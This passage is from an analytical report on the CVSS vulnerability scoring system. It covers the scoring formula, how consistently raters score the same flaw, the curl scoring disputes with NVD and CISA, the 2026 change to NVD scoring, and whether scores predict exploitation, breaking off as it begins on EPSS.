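A second formula applies when scope is changed. Impact becomes 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)^15, the sum of impact and exploitability is multiplied by 1.08, and the weights for privileges required rise to 0.68 for low and 0.50 for high. The total can exceed 10, so the formula caps it there. Without changed scope, the highest possible score is 9.8. The fifteenth-power term subtracts about 0.6 points from impact if all three losses are high, less than 0.1 if two are high and the third is none, and practically nothing for smaller losses. It seems meant to hold down scores near the top of the scale.

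The CVSS formula handles one comparison better than DREAD, which, as described in Microsoft's 2003 guide, could rank a trivial leak above an attack that gave full control. In CVSS, with scope unchanged, the most damaging attack scores at least 6.0, however difficult it is, and the least damaging scores at most 5.3, however easy it is. This order is sensible, although both scores are rated Medium.

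### Bands, versions and optional adjustments

Version 3.1 attaches a label to each range of scores: None for 0.0, Low for 0.1 to 3.9, Medium for 4.0 to 6.9, High for 7.0 to 8.9, and Critical for 9.0 to 10.0. So the click in the example lowers the flaw from Critical to High. Using the labels is optional. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* lists only Low, Medium and High for version 2.0 scores, with High covering 7.0 to 10.0.

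A new version of CVSS can also change a flaw's score. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, has a base score of 5.0 in version 2 and 7.5 in version 3 (Manion, 2017, *Desperately Seeking Severity*). The version 2 vector records a "partial" loss of confidentiality, while the version 3 vector records a "high" one. That fits the newer definition, which lists the theft of a web server's private encryption keys as an example of a high loss.

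The formula gives the three kinds of loss identical weights, so a flaw that exposes a server's secret keys scores 7.5, the same as an equally easy attack that only knocks the server offline. Different organizations, such as a hospital and a newspaper, might disagree about which is worse.

CVSS lets organisations adjust the score. Its *environmental* metrics let an organisation specify, for instance, that confidentiality matters more than availability on a particular system. Its *temporal* metrics record whether attack code exists, whether there is a patch and how well confirmed the report is. In version 3.1 the temporal metrics can only reduce a score, and a 9.8 can fall no lower than 7.8. Manion points out that attack code spreading as a worm has a weight of 1.0, the same as having no information about attack code, so learning that a worm is spreading doesn't raise a flaw's score if nobody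 had assessed whether attack code existed. Organisations that publish scores usually give only the base score.

### Fitting an equation to expert opinion

The weights and multipliers were chosen to fit a committee's judgments, not data about attacks. The committee, FIRST's CVSS Special Interest Group, is made up of volunteers from software companies, government bodies and elsewhere. It maintains the system and developed the version 3 formula in 2014 and 2015. As Mell and colleagues describe it, the committee first wrote down a vector for each of a set of real vulnerabilities, then used its own judgment to sort the vectors into five levels: Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High and Critical. Each level had a target range of scores, and mathematicians from the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche looked for an equation that would put every vector within its range. Because only four bands had scores above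 zero, they could place MedLow vectors in either Low or Medium, and MedHigh vectors in either Medium or High, whichever made the fit easier. Finally, the committee checked the equation's scores for some of the vectors it had not sorted.

Manion, who contributed to CVSS, puts the method more bluntly: "Experts score and rank severity then create math to fit."

The equation looks arbitrary because it is a way of filling in a table. The eight questions allow 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,592 vectors, too many for a committee to rate by hand, so its members rated some and used the equation to score the rest. The scale has only 101 values, from 0.0 to 10.0, so many vectors must share a score. The formula also never produces some of these values; for example, the smallest score above zero is 1.6.

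The mathematicians couldn't find an equation that put every vector in the severity band the experts had chosen. FIRST therefore accepts a deviation of up to 0.5 points, a figure it describes as a consensus and as carried over from version 2. This is the furthest that any vector in the hand-rated set may fall outside its proper band, not a margin of error on each score. If the experts called a vector High and it scores 7.1, its deviation is zero, even if they would have preferred 8.5. If it scores 9.3, its deviation is 0.4, because the High band ends at 8.9.

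FIRST gives the example of a vector that should be High but could score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. A score of 6.6 would be labelled Medium, although the experts who designed the system considered the flaw High. FIRST says it can't simply correct such cases, because changing a weight to fix one vector's score may make others less accurate.

FIRST has not published the hand-rated vectors, so outsiders can't check the 0.5 figure or repeat the fitting.

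In version 2, at least, the designers cared about the spread of scores as well as severity. According to a history of that version by CVSS-SIG, the committee behind it, NIST statisticians reviewed the formula partly because scores clustered around a few values, and the committee tried to spread them out. A wider spread makes flaws easier to sort, but it also means that some of the difference between two scores reflects how the committee wanted scores to be distributed.

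### The case against the arithmetic

Jonathan Spring, Art Manion and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute criticized the formula in a 2018 paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*, and again in a 2021 article, *Time to Change the CVSS?* TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that they considered CVSS widely misused and thought it might be doing more harm than good. The misuse they describe is mostly treating severity as risk, but they also object to the mathematics.

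The answers to CVSS questions are ordinal. "Adjacent" is worse than "local", but the definitions don't specify how much worse. CVSS still assigns them weights of 0.62 and 0.55 and multiplies these by other weights. Mell and colleagues quote critics who parody this as claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". The specification doesn't explain why the weights have those values or why the equation takes the form it does. The weights also determine how much a change in one factor offsets a change in another, even when the two have no natural common unit, such as the difficulty of an attack and the secrecy of a file.

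In the table above, for example, three changes each lower the 9.8 flaw to 8.8: the attacker must be on a neighbouring network, must have an ordinary account, or must get a victim to click. The scores match because all three answers have a weight of 0.62. These obstacles are very unlikely to reduce the severity of an attack by exactly the same amount, and there is no argument in the specification that they do.

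The choice of weight can also decide the label. The weight for "required" user interaction only has to be lower than the 0.85 for "none" to keep the answers in order. Any such value above about 0.662 would have kept the 9.8 flaw Critical when a click is required, while 0.62 makes it High. A defender of CVSS can reasonably reply that the fitting was supposed to rule out wrong weights, since the experts had views about which flaws were Critical. But without the hand-rated vectors, outsiders can't tell how tightly those views constrained this weight.

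CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute, the critics' own institution. One of CERT/CC's design goals for managing vulnerabilities is that inputs and outputs should both be qualitative, without unjustified shifts to calculation in between.

Howland, in *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken*, concludes that CVSS cannot meaningfully describe severity, let alone risk, on three grounds: the formula lacks justification, the specification is inconsistent, and scores do not correlate with exploitation. The lack of correlation with exploitation bears more on risk than on severity. The lack of justification doesn't establish that the scores are wrong, because an equation with no theory behind it might still put vulnerabilities in the right order. Checking that order requires comparing the scores with another measure of severity.

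### NIST's test

Mell and colleagues made that comparison. They took the 66 vectors that NVD used most, which covered 90 percent of its version 3.1 entries, and recruited 12 members of the CVSS committee. Spring, the lead author of the critique, was the second author of their report and one of the 12.

A program showed each expert two vectors side by side, and the expert judged whether the first was much less severe, less severe, equally severe, more severe or much more severe than the second. The program used these answers to build a complete ranking. The experts were supposed to rely on their own opinions, not on CVSS scores. The work took them three and a half hours on average.

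The researchers combined the 12 rankings by a vote on every pair of vectors. One vote for "more severe" and one for "less severe" together counted as a vote for "equal", so a pair that split the experts four to four, with two calling it equal, was ranked equal. This produced a single ranking with 16 severity levels. The researchers then searched for scores that fitted this ranking and were as close as possible to the CVSS scores. For example, if the experts consider three vectors equal but CVSS gives them 7.2, 7.5 and 7.8, giving all three 7.5 makes them equal and moves the scores by 0.3, 0 and 0.3, an average of 0.2.

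Across the 66 vectors, the scores had to move by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The deviation was 0.2 points, well within FIRST's 0.5. Only one vector changed band, from Medium with a CVSS score of 6.8 to High with an adjusted score of 7.2. It describes an attack from a neighbouring network by someone who already has an administrator's account and gains complete control.

These are good results for the formula. Mell and colleagues agree with the critics that the arithmetic is invalid in most cases and that the process behind it was opaque. But they argue that this is acceptable if people use the scores only to rank vectors, because the equation is then a black box that needs testing rather than explaining. Their argument holds only for ranking, so it doesn't justify averaging CVSS scores.

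The test favored CVSS in some ways. The experts never gave a vector a number or a label. Instead, the researchers built the comparison scores by adjusting CVSS's own scores as little as possible, so nearly all of them unsurprisingly stayed in the same band, and the test can't show whether High should begin at 7.0. The experts also maintained CVSS and may have remembered that a certain vector scores 9.8, though they were told to ignore such knowledge. NIST's 95 percent range for the average distance, 0.11 to 0.15, is also too narrow. It spans one standard deviation on either side instead of the usual two, and that standard deviation comes from 12 reruns that each left out one expert, so any two reruns shared 10 of their 11 raters.

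Mell and colleagues acknowledge that the other 2,430 vectors with a score above zero remain untested. These vectors account for only a tenth of NVD's entries, but the equation is most needed for them because committee members are less likely to have thought about them.

The close match is with the experts as a group, and individual experts differed much more. On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5 percent of the pairs and put the two vectors in opposite orders for 14.4 percent. One expert, who had finished in 43 minutes, offered to repeat the exercise more carefully, and the second ranking differed from the first on 27.9 percent of pairs. The experts were comparing vectors that were already filled in, so none of the disagreement came from reading a flaw's description differently.

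The test supports the claim that the formula reproduces the maintainers' collective opinion about common kinds of flaws, but it doesn't show whether that opinion is correct. Neither the experts' comparisons nor the calculations used any record of what attackers did or the losses they caused. If most of the committee shared a mistake, the test would have counted the formula's agreement with it as a success.

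### What version 4.0 changed

For version 4.0, the maintainers largely stopped multiplying weights. They sorted the possible vectors into groups of roughly equal severity, and experts compared the groups. The resulting order determined the scores, with small adjustments to separate vectors within a group. NIST had used a similar method to test version 3, but not to produce its scores. The change answers the objection that nobody could justify a weight of 0.62, but the scores still rest on expert opinion, and the gaps between them still aren't meaningful.

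Version 4.0 also changed the questions. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists three answers for user interaction: none, passive and active. Passive means the victim only does something ordinary, such as visiting a web page, and active means the victim has to take a deliberate step, such as dismissing a security warning. Version 3.1 counted both as "required".

Version 4.0 replaces Scope with separate questions about confidentiality, integrity and availability for the vulnerable system and for any systems beyond it. In version 3.1, a rater who decided that scope had changed then scored the losses of whichever component suffered more. Raters no longer have to decide where one security authority ends and choose a formula accordingly, but they must answer six questions about losses instead of three. Version 4.0 also adds a question about conditions that must hold in the target system before an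 attack can work. The number of possible base vectors rises from 2,592 to 104,976, while the number of possible scores stays at 101.

Version 4.0 also replaces the temporal metrics with *threat* metrics. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the version 4.0 specification, a base score is calculated using the most severe values for the threat and environmental metrics until someone fills them in. An organisation that uses only the published base score therefore gets a number calculated as if attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

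## Do different people give the same vulnerability the same score?

The CVSS formula always turns the same eight answers into the same score, so two people who score a flaw differently must have answered at least one question differently. Wunder and colleagues studied how often that happens. In the winter of 2020/21, 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years scored software flaws from short descriptions, using version 3.1. Of these, 97 people scored one set of four flaws and 99 scored a different set of four, including one in the MyPallete banking app.

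The researchers deliberately chose questions that cause arguments at work, as identified by three experienced evaluators and then 18 more in a pilot survey. They analysed agreement on three of these questions: attack vector, user interaction and scope. The results therefore probably overstate how much people disagree on an average CVSS question. The flaws were ordinary, though. Five of the eight belong to the top three types in a 2022 ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

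The study did not analyse agreement on the three questions about losses, because the answers depend too much on details that a short description leaves out. Participants made 67 comments about missing context on those questions, compared with 9 on scope. The two MyPallete scores, 4.8 and 7.4, differ only because of the answers about losses, so the questions excluded from the analysis can change a score by 2.6 points.

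### Where the raters split

Two of the flaws involve cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a trusted website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click a link the attacker has prepared. In the stored kind, the code sits on the website and runs for everyone who opens the page. Two others involve malicious PDF files, which the victim opens in Google Chrome or Adobe Acrobat.

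The last column gives Finn's coefficient, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random answers.

| Flaw | Question | Participants' answers | FIRST's answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF in Chrome | Attack vector | Network 70%, local 30% | Network | 0.33 |
| PDF in Acrobat | Attack vector | Local 60%, network 40% | Local | 0.21 |
| MyPallete | Attack vector | Network 60%, adjacent nearly 30% | Network | 0.75 |
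| Reflected scripting | User interaction | Required 76% | Required | 0.25 |
| Stored scripting | User interaction | Required 58% | Required | 0.02 |
| Both scripting flaws | Scope | Unchanged about 60%, changed about 40% | Changed | 0.04 each |
| Both PDF flaws and a database flaw | Scope | Unchanged about 60%, changed about 40% | Unchanged | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Under FIRST's rule for the PDF flaws, the attack vector is "network" if the faulty program receives the malicious file from the network itself, as Chrome does. It is "local" if another program receives the file and passes it on, as when someone saves an e-mail attachment and opens it in Acrobat. But this guidance is spread over two documents, and 30 to 40 percent of the participants gave answers that contradict it.

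Participants disagreed about whether visiting a web page counts as user interaction in stored cross-site scripting. In its examples, FIRST treats it as user interaction, but two participants picked at random would have agreed only 51 percent of the time.

The split on scope was nearly the same for every flaw, which makes the results worse than the split alone suggests. About 40 percent of participants answered "changed" both for the scripting flaws, where FIRST gives the same answer, and for the others, where it doesn't. You can therefore learn almost nothing about a flaw from an answer of "changed", and one participant wrote that if you ask ten people about scope, "you get 10 coin tosses".

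Each set contained five questions that Wunder and colleagues could mark against FIRST's examples. People who received the set with the scripting flaws got an average of 2.7 right. Each of those five questions had two possible answers, so guessing at random would have averaged 2.5. The other group averaged 3.2.

### How Finn's coefficient treats near misses

Cohen's kappa works out chance agreement from how often each rater uses each answer over many cases. Finn's coefficient can describe agreement on a single flaw. It gives each answer a number and compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random choices would produce:

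Finn's coefficient = 1 − (variance of the actual ratings / variance of random ratings)

Attack vector is coded as 1 for physical, 2 for local, 3 for adjacent and 4 for network. Random choices among the four have a variance of 1.25. For the Chrome vulnerability, 70 percent of participants chose network and 30 percent chose local, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 2² = 0.84 and the coefficient is 1 − 0.84 / 1.25 = 0.33. If the 30 percent had chosen adjacent, which is one step from network instead of two, just as many people would have disagreed with the majority, but the variance would have been 0.21 and the coefficient 0.83.

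This is why MyPallete gets 0.75, although participants split over it much as they did over the PDF flaws. Wunder and colleagues point out that the coefficient assumes neighbouring answers are equally far apart. CVSS doesn't space them equally. Moving from network to adjacent lowers the weight by 0.23, while moving from adjacent to local lowers it by only 0.07.

Changing MyPallete's attack vector from network to adjacent, while keeping NVD's other answers, lowers its score from 7.4 to 6.8 and its label from High to Medium. For the two PDF flaws, choosing local instead of network lowers the score from 8.8 to 7.8, which is still High. So MyPallete, which has by far the best coefficient, is the only one of the three flaws whose label changes with the disputed answer.

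The user interaction and scope questions have only two possible answers, so near misses can't affect them. Random choices between two answers have a variance of 0.25. The 58 to 42 split on stored cross-site scripting has a variance of 0.244, so the coefficient is close to zero.

### What the disputed answers do to a score

Suppose a stored scripting flaw is reachable over the network and easy to attack, the attacker needs no account, and the losses of confidentiality and integrity are both low. The answers on scope and user interaction then lead to four possible scores:

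| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| **User interaction required** | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| **No user interaction** | 6.5 | 7.2 |

Following FIRST's guidance gives a score of 6.1. Three of the four scores are Medium and the other is High. If raters split over this flaw as the participants did over the survey's stored flaw, and their answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 17 percent would rate it High, and two raters picked at random would put it in different bands 28 percent of the time.

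The stored flaw in the survey was slightly less severe, because the attacker needed an ordinary account. The same four combinations give 4.6, 5.4, 5.4 and 6.4, all of them Medium. Two people can disagree on both questions and still get 5.4, if one answers "required" and "changed" and the other answers "none" and "unchanged". A study would miss this disagreement if it compared only scores. If it compared only answers, it would count disagreements that don't change the label.

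Some participants chose their answers to fit a score they already had in mind. The remaining two items in the survey were weaknesses that help an attacker but do no harm on their own. One was a web server that reveals its software version, and the other was a missing setting that would have made it harder for malicious scripts to read a cookie. CVSS scores a flaw 0 if it causes no loss, but only 9.2 percent of participants gave the first item that score and 7.1 percent the second. NVD scores them 5.3 and 6.1. One participant thought the score was too high and answered "physical" for attack vector just to lower it to Low. Another was reluctant to record no loss of confidentiality because the result would be 0. People negotiated DREAD ratings in much the same way.

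### The same people nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 of the participants took a second survey. Each of them scored two flaws that they had scored before, mixed with two that were new to them. Wunder and colleagues compared the severity labels:

| Flaw | People | Same label | Lower | Higher | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scripting | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 | 41% |
| Server reveals its version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 | 34% |
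| PDF in Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 44% |
| Missing cookie setting | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 56% |

Roughly 35 to 55 percent of people changed their rating for any one flaw, but 68 percent changed at least one rating. The second figure is higher because each person repeated two ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 percent) differed from the first time. These came from 40 people, of whom 11 changed both ratings and 29 changed one.

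About 68 percent of people changed at least one rating, which matches what we would expect from the rates in the table if changing one rating made people no more likely to change the other. With four repeated flaws instead of two, the figure would probably have been close to 90 percent, so the 43 percent is a better guide to the stability of a single rating. The match also suggests that the problem isn't confined to a few careless raters. If it were, more people would have changed both ratings and fewer would have changed only one.

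Ratings went down in 24 cases and up in 27, so people had not simply become stricter or more lenient. People probably change their ratings of typical flaws less than 43 percent of the time, because the researchers picked the scripting flaw and the PDF flaw that had caused more disagreement in the first survey, and the other two items fit CVSS badly.

### Does knowledge or experience help?

Wunder and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how well each trait predicted correct answers, holding the others constant. People who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring did better by about 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly half an answer out of five. The best predictor was the score on a seven-question quiz about details in the documents. On one question, only 38 percent of participants correctly answered that the availability metric covers the operation of the affected component but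 not its data.

Years of experience with CVSS made no detectable difference, and neither did how well people thought they knew the documents. FIRST's online courses didn't help either, but few participants had taken one, so this was a weak test. All the personal traits together explained about 12 percent of the variation.

The study's design partly explains why people who used FIRST's documents got more answers right, since those documents define the correct answers. People who look things up may also be more careful in general. Even so, there is a lot of room for improvement, since about 30 percent of participants had never read the documents and only about a quarter used them while scoring.

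*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) did find some benefit from experience. The researchers recruited 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 information security students, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years in the field. After a short seminar, everyone had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws with CVSS version 3, which none of them had used before. The researchers drew the flaws at random from 100 that the CVSS committee had used to develop the standard, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the committee's. They left out the scope metric because committee members were still arguing about it.

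Security knowledge clearly helped. The security students' odds of a wrong answer about losses, for instance, were less than half those of the computer science students. The professionals did better than the security students only on user interaction. Each year of experience cut the professionals' odds of a mistake by 14 percent on user interaction and by 20 percent on privileges required, but had no clear effect on the other five questions. Knowing about attack techniques helped with attack vector and attack complexity.

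The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Allodi and colleagues measured years of work in security among people new to CVSS version 3, whereas Wunder and colleagues measured years of using CVSS among existing users. The earlier finding is also weak, because only 13 of the 19 professionals described their backgrounds, and testing several traits against seven questions can easily produce an effect or two by chance.

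For one of the 30 flaws, in a Windows program that opens fax cover pages, Allodi and colleagues print the answers of one randomly chosen member of each group. The computer science student got all seven answers wrong and was confident about them. The security student and the professional each made one mistake. If scope is unchanged, the committee's answers give a score of 7.8, compared with 7.3 for the security student, 8.4 for the professional and 5.0 for the computer science student. The security student's and the professional's scores differ by 1.1 points, although both are rated High.

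### Evidence that raters agree

Over the whole experiment, Allodi and colleagues found that wrong answers were common but large mistakes were rare. Error rates on some questions ran from 30 to 60 percent, but nearly all the errors were off by a single step, such as "low" instead of "high", and the participants' overall scores were only slightly off the committee's. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when the formula combines the answers, so a score may be more accurate than the answers behind it. That is reassuring for someone who wants a rough idea of severity, but less so for a team that acts on a cut-off, because a single step can move a flaw from one band to the next, as it does for MyPallete.

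In an older study, *An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, Holm and Afridi (2015) had 384 people score flaws with version 2. Each person scored three flaws that everyone received and seven drawn at random from the NVD. According to Wunder and colleagues, 38 percent of the ratings fell in a different severity band from the NVD's. The other 62 percent is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because version 2 has only three bands and most of the NVD's scores under it were Medium. A rater could have matched the NVD fairly often without assessing the flaws carefully.

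Johnson, Lagerström and colleagues (2016) reported the most favourable result in *Can the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Be Trusted?* They compared the version 2 scores in five vulnerability databases, including the NVD. Nobody knew the correct answers, so they used a Bayesian model to infer the most probable ones from the databases' imperfect answers. They concluded that CVSS data are quite trustworthy, except for the answers to a few questions.

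Unlike the surveys, this is evidence about how professional organisations score real flaws. But the model uses agreement between databases to estimate the correct score, which works only if the databases make their mistakes independently. If one database copies another's score, as the Spanish institute probably copied NVD's for MyPallete, or if all of them rely on the same misleading description, their mistakes will match and the model will treat the wrong score as correct.

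People also agree fairly well when someone else has already answered the questions. In *The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021), three computer security researchers compared the 65 most common vectors in the NVD in pairs and judged which of each pair was more severe. None of the three was an experienced vulnerability analyst, yet their rankings were far more consistent with each other than random ones. The rankings of the 12 experts in NIST's later test were also far more consistent than random ones, although any two experts differed on more than a fifth of the pairs. Much of the disagreement in ordinary scoring therefore seems to arise when people translate a description of a flaw into answers.

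In Wunder and colleagues' survey of CVSS users, 85 percent thought that CVSS was inconsistent and 80 percent thought it useful. Participants valued it as a shared language for telling customers and colleagues about a flaw, and one liked its questions but disliked the scoring. Two people whose scores are far apart can also compare their vectors to see which answers they disagree on, and discuss those. But the fact that users find CVSS useful is little evidence that a team can rely on a score that one person produced alone. Reviews by co-workers should catch some of the disagreement that the researchers found between individuals, and 55 percent of participants said that their scores are always or often reviewed this way.

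All these figures come from version 3.1 or earlier and may not apply to version 4.0. Version 4.0 dropped the scope question, which caused the most disagreement in the survey, and its new "passive" answer for user interaction may settle the disagreement over stored cross-site scripting. But it also gives raters more answers to choose from on user interaction and more questions about losses, the kind of question that drew the most complaints about missing context in the survey. Repeating the survey with the same vulnerabilities and version 4.0 would show whether raters agree more or less than before.

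### When institutions disagree

Disagreements over scores can have wider effects in public databases, because many companies act on those scores. Baines's *Who to Trust?* attributes much of the popularity of CVSS to the NVD, which included a base score and a vector in every entry. So a single NVD analyst's answers could end up in security tools around the world.

The people who write a program sometimes rate its flaws very differently from the NVD. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet and has, by his count, more than twenty billion installations. In March 2023 his project announced a flaw, CVE-2023-27536, and rated it Low. The NVD scored it 9.8, or Critical. *NVD Damage (continue)* (2023) quotes his blog post about an e-mail he sent the NVD calling the rating "ridiculous". Stenberg reported that the NVD lowered the score to 7.5, or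 High, after he complained, and he objected to that too.

A second dispute, in December 2024, moved faster. The curl project rated another flaw, CVE-2024-11053, Low. The NVD had fallen behind by then, and heise online's *Vulnerability assessment* reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had taken over most of the work of adding missing scores. On 11 December, CISA scored the flaw 9.1, or Critical, and some security news sites reported a critical problem in curl.

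Stenberg (2024), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*, says that he learned of the score on a Sunday afternoon and at 15:42 sent CISA a correction proposing 5.3 (Medium). At 18:13 CISA lowered the rating from Critical to Low, with a score of 3.4, instead of adopting his correction. In *CVSS is dead to us*, Stenberg says that CISA gave no explanation and that 5.3 was a score he could get the calculator to produce, so he too had apparently chosen a score first and then found inputs to match.

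Curl and the agencies disagree partly because they measure different things. Stenberg complains that CVSS ignores how few people a flaw affects and whether it exists only on an unusual platform. Those facts affect risk more than severity, and curl's team considers them when it chooses a label. A flaw can therefore reasonably have a fairly high CVSS score and a Low rating from curl. But this can't explain why the NVD lowered a score from 9.8 to 7.5 or CISA lowered one from 9.1 to 3.4, because each agency used CVSS both times.

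Stenberg blames the way the agencies work. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers in 2024, in every kind of product, and no agency can employ experts on all of them. The analysts read a short description, click some answers and go on to the next flaw. That explanation sounds plausible, and Wunder and colleagues' participants also worked from short descriptions. A reader who replied to Stenberg's post similarly argued that someone who doesn't know the software can answer each question with "oh, probably not" or "well, possibly", and the score will be low or high accordingly.

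His examples are not a fair sample, though, because he wrote about the two scores that angered him most. They show how large a disagreement can be, but not how often one occurs. The curl team understands its code far better than CISA does, but it also has reasons to prefer low ratings, because alarmed users send it questions and the amount it pays people who report flaws depends on the rating. It also can't know how all those installations use curl, so another reader asked why anyone should trust its judgment of severity either.

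Stenberg's team ends its policy against CVSS by saying, "Deciding between four different severity levels is hard enough for us." Stenberg doubts that version 4.0 will help, because he thinks no single score can suit everyone who uses a program as widespread as curl.

### Who scores vulnerabilities now

Until April 2026, the NVD's policy was to publish its own score for every vulnerability, even if the submitting organisation had already provided one, so anyone could compare the two. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that the NVD would stop routinely giving a second score. The NVD had added details such as scores and lists of affected products to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind. Submissions had grown by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same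 period of 2025.

The NVD still lists every vulnerability, but it now gives priority to three groups. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), these are flaws in software the US federal government uses, flaws in software a 2021 executive order classes as critical, and flaws in CISA's KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities attackers are known to have used. The rest wait with no set date, as does the backlog of entries from before March 2026. Users can e-mail the NVD to ask it to analyse a particular flaw or give it a separate score. The NVD may still replace a submitted score that it thinks doesn't fit the flaw.

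Maintainers who supply their own scores should therefore have fewer disputes like Stenberg's with the NVD. His project won't benefit much, because it refuses to publish CVSS scores, which leaves CISA or the NVD to supply them. For other projects, the score in a database is now more likely to be the vendor's own. A vendor knows its product best but may not want to call its flaws Critical. A company that sorts flaws by score is also comparing numbers from many raters, and in Wunder and colleagues' survey even experienced CVSS users often disagreed about the same flaw.

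The change will also make disagreement harder to measure. When the NVD scored everything, a researcher could compare its scores with the vendors' across thousands of flaws, including the many on which they agreed. From now on, a flaw will tend to get a second score only when somebody objects to the first. Comparing the scores for those flaws would greatly overstate disagreement, and flaws with only one score can't show any.

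## Do CVSS scores show which vulnerabilities will be attacked?

Attackers use only a small share of the vulnerabilities that become public. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, gathered reports from network sensors around the world. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded attacks on 12,243 of the 192,035 vulnerabilities published by the end of that period, or 6.4 percent. In research that Jacobs and colleagues cite, the median company fixed only about 15 percent of its open vulnerabilities in a month, so security teams want to know which ones attackers will use. Many teams look to CVSS scores for the answer. The scores wouldn't help them if they had nothing to do with attacks, even if raters agreed on every score.

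### Effort, coverage and efficiency

Suppose a company has 10,000 flaws in its software, and attackers will exploit 500 of them. The company fixes every flaw that scores 7.0 or more. This rule flags 5,500 flaws, including 410 of the 500 that attackers will exploit. Three numbers describe the result:

- *Effort* is the share of all flaws that the rule flags: 5,500 / 10,000 = 55%.
- *Coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that the rule flags: 410 / 500 = 82%.
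- *Efficiency* is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit: 410 / 5,500 = 7.5%.

A company that picked 5,500 flaws at random would catch about 275 of the 500, or 55 percent. The rule catches 82 percent, which is 1.5 times as many. This ratio is the rule's coverage divided by its effort. Coverage alone is not enough to judge a rule, because a rule that flags every flaw has perfect coverage but doesn't help a company choose which ones to fix.

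The invented numbers are close to real ones. Jacobs and colleagues found that 58.1 percent of all published flaws had a CVSS score of 7.0 or more. Fixing all of these would have covered 82.1 percent of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in December 2022, which is 1.4 times the share covered by fixing the same number of flaws at random.

### High scores against random choice

In 2010, Bozorgi and colleagues found, as a side result, that the part of the CVSS score describing how easy a vulnerability is to attack did not correlate well with whether Exploit-DB, a public collection of attack code, had code for it. Allodi and Massacci point out in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013) that this could mean either that the score is a poor measure or that Exploit-DB is a poor record of attacks. Security researchers often publish attack code to earn a reward or show their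 skill, and criminals may never use it.

Allodi and Massacci therefore looked for evidence of real attacks, using a method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. In a *case-control study*, researchers start with people who have a disease, choose similar people who don't, and check whether the suspected cause is more common in the first group. Here the cases were 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers use, and the suspected cause was a high CVSS score. Allodi and Massacci compared these flaws with random samples from the NVD, from Exploit-DB, and from a set of 114 flaws used by exploit kits, which are ready-made attack tools sold on the black market. They drew samples that resembled the exploited flaws, so that differences in the kind of flaw would not distort the comparison.

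Allodi and Massacci estimated in 2013 that a team that relied on CVSS scores alone would reduce its risk by about 3 percent. A team that also considered whether attack code was public or criminals were selling an exploit could reduce it by up to 60 percent. In the journal version of the study, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), they concluded that fixing a flaw because of its high score was equivalent to picking flaws at random, and that knowing about public attack code or exploits for sale helped much more.

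CVSS looks better in the 2013 paper's raw counts than in the comparison with random choice. The scores are from CVSS version 2, and Allodi and Massacci defined the bands themselves.

| CVSS score | Flaws in the NVD | Exploited, according to Symantec | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |
| All | 49,599 | 1,277 | 2.6% |

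A team that fixed everything scoring 9 or more would have had an effort of 14 percent and a coverage of 48 percent, 3.4 times the coverage expected from choosing at random. With a cut-off of 6, which Allodi and Massacci used when they treated the score as a medical test, the advantage falls to 1.4 times. Their matching probably explains some of the gap too. They matched flaws partly on answers used to calculate the CVSS score, which would have removed part of the difference between high and low scores.

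CVSS scores gave some indication of which flaws were attacked, mostly at the very top of the scale. But more than 90 percent of the flaws scoring 9 or more had no recorded attack, and slightly more than half of the attacked flaws scored below 9.

Black-market exploit kits were a far better sign of which flaws were attacked. Symantec had seen attacks on 76 percent of the flaws in the kits, but on only 4 percent of those with public attack code that were in no kit, and on 2 percent of the rest. Exploit kits are made for attacking people, so some of this difference is to be expected. The kits are also of limited use to defenders, because they contained only 6 or 7 percent of the exploited flaws and most companies don't have researchers inside criminal forums.

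CVSS scores seem to be more informative about exploits already on sale to criminals. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined 78 exploits from one underground market. Exploits for flaws scoring below 9 had much lower odds of large-scale use. Attackers were also more likely to use exploits that cost less or drew more replies from other market members, information that a description of the flaw would not include.

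### How EPSS predicts attacks

The *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. FIRST publishes EPSS scores between 0 and 1 every day. Jacobs and colleagues, who built the model, describe how version 3 works:

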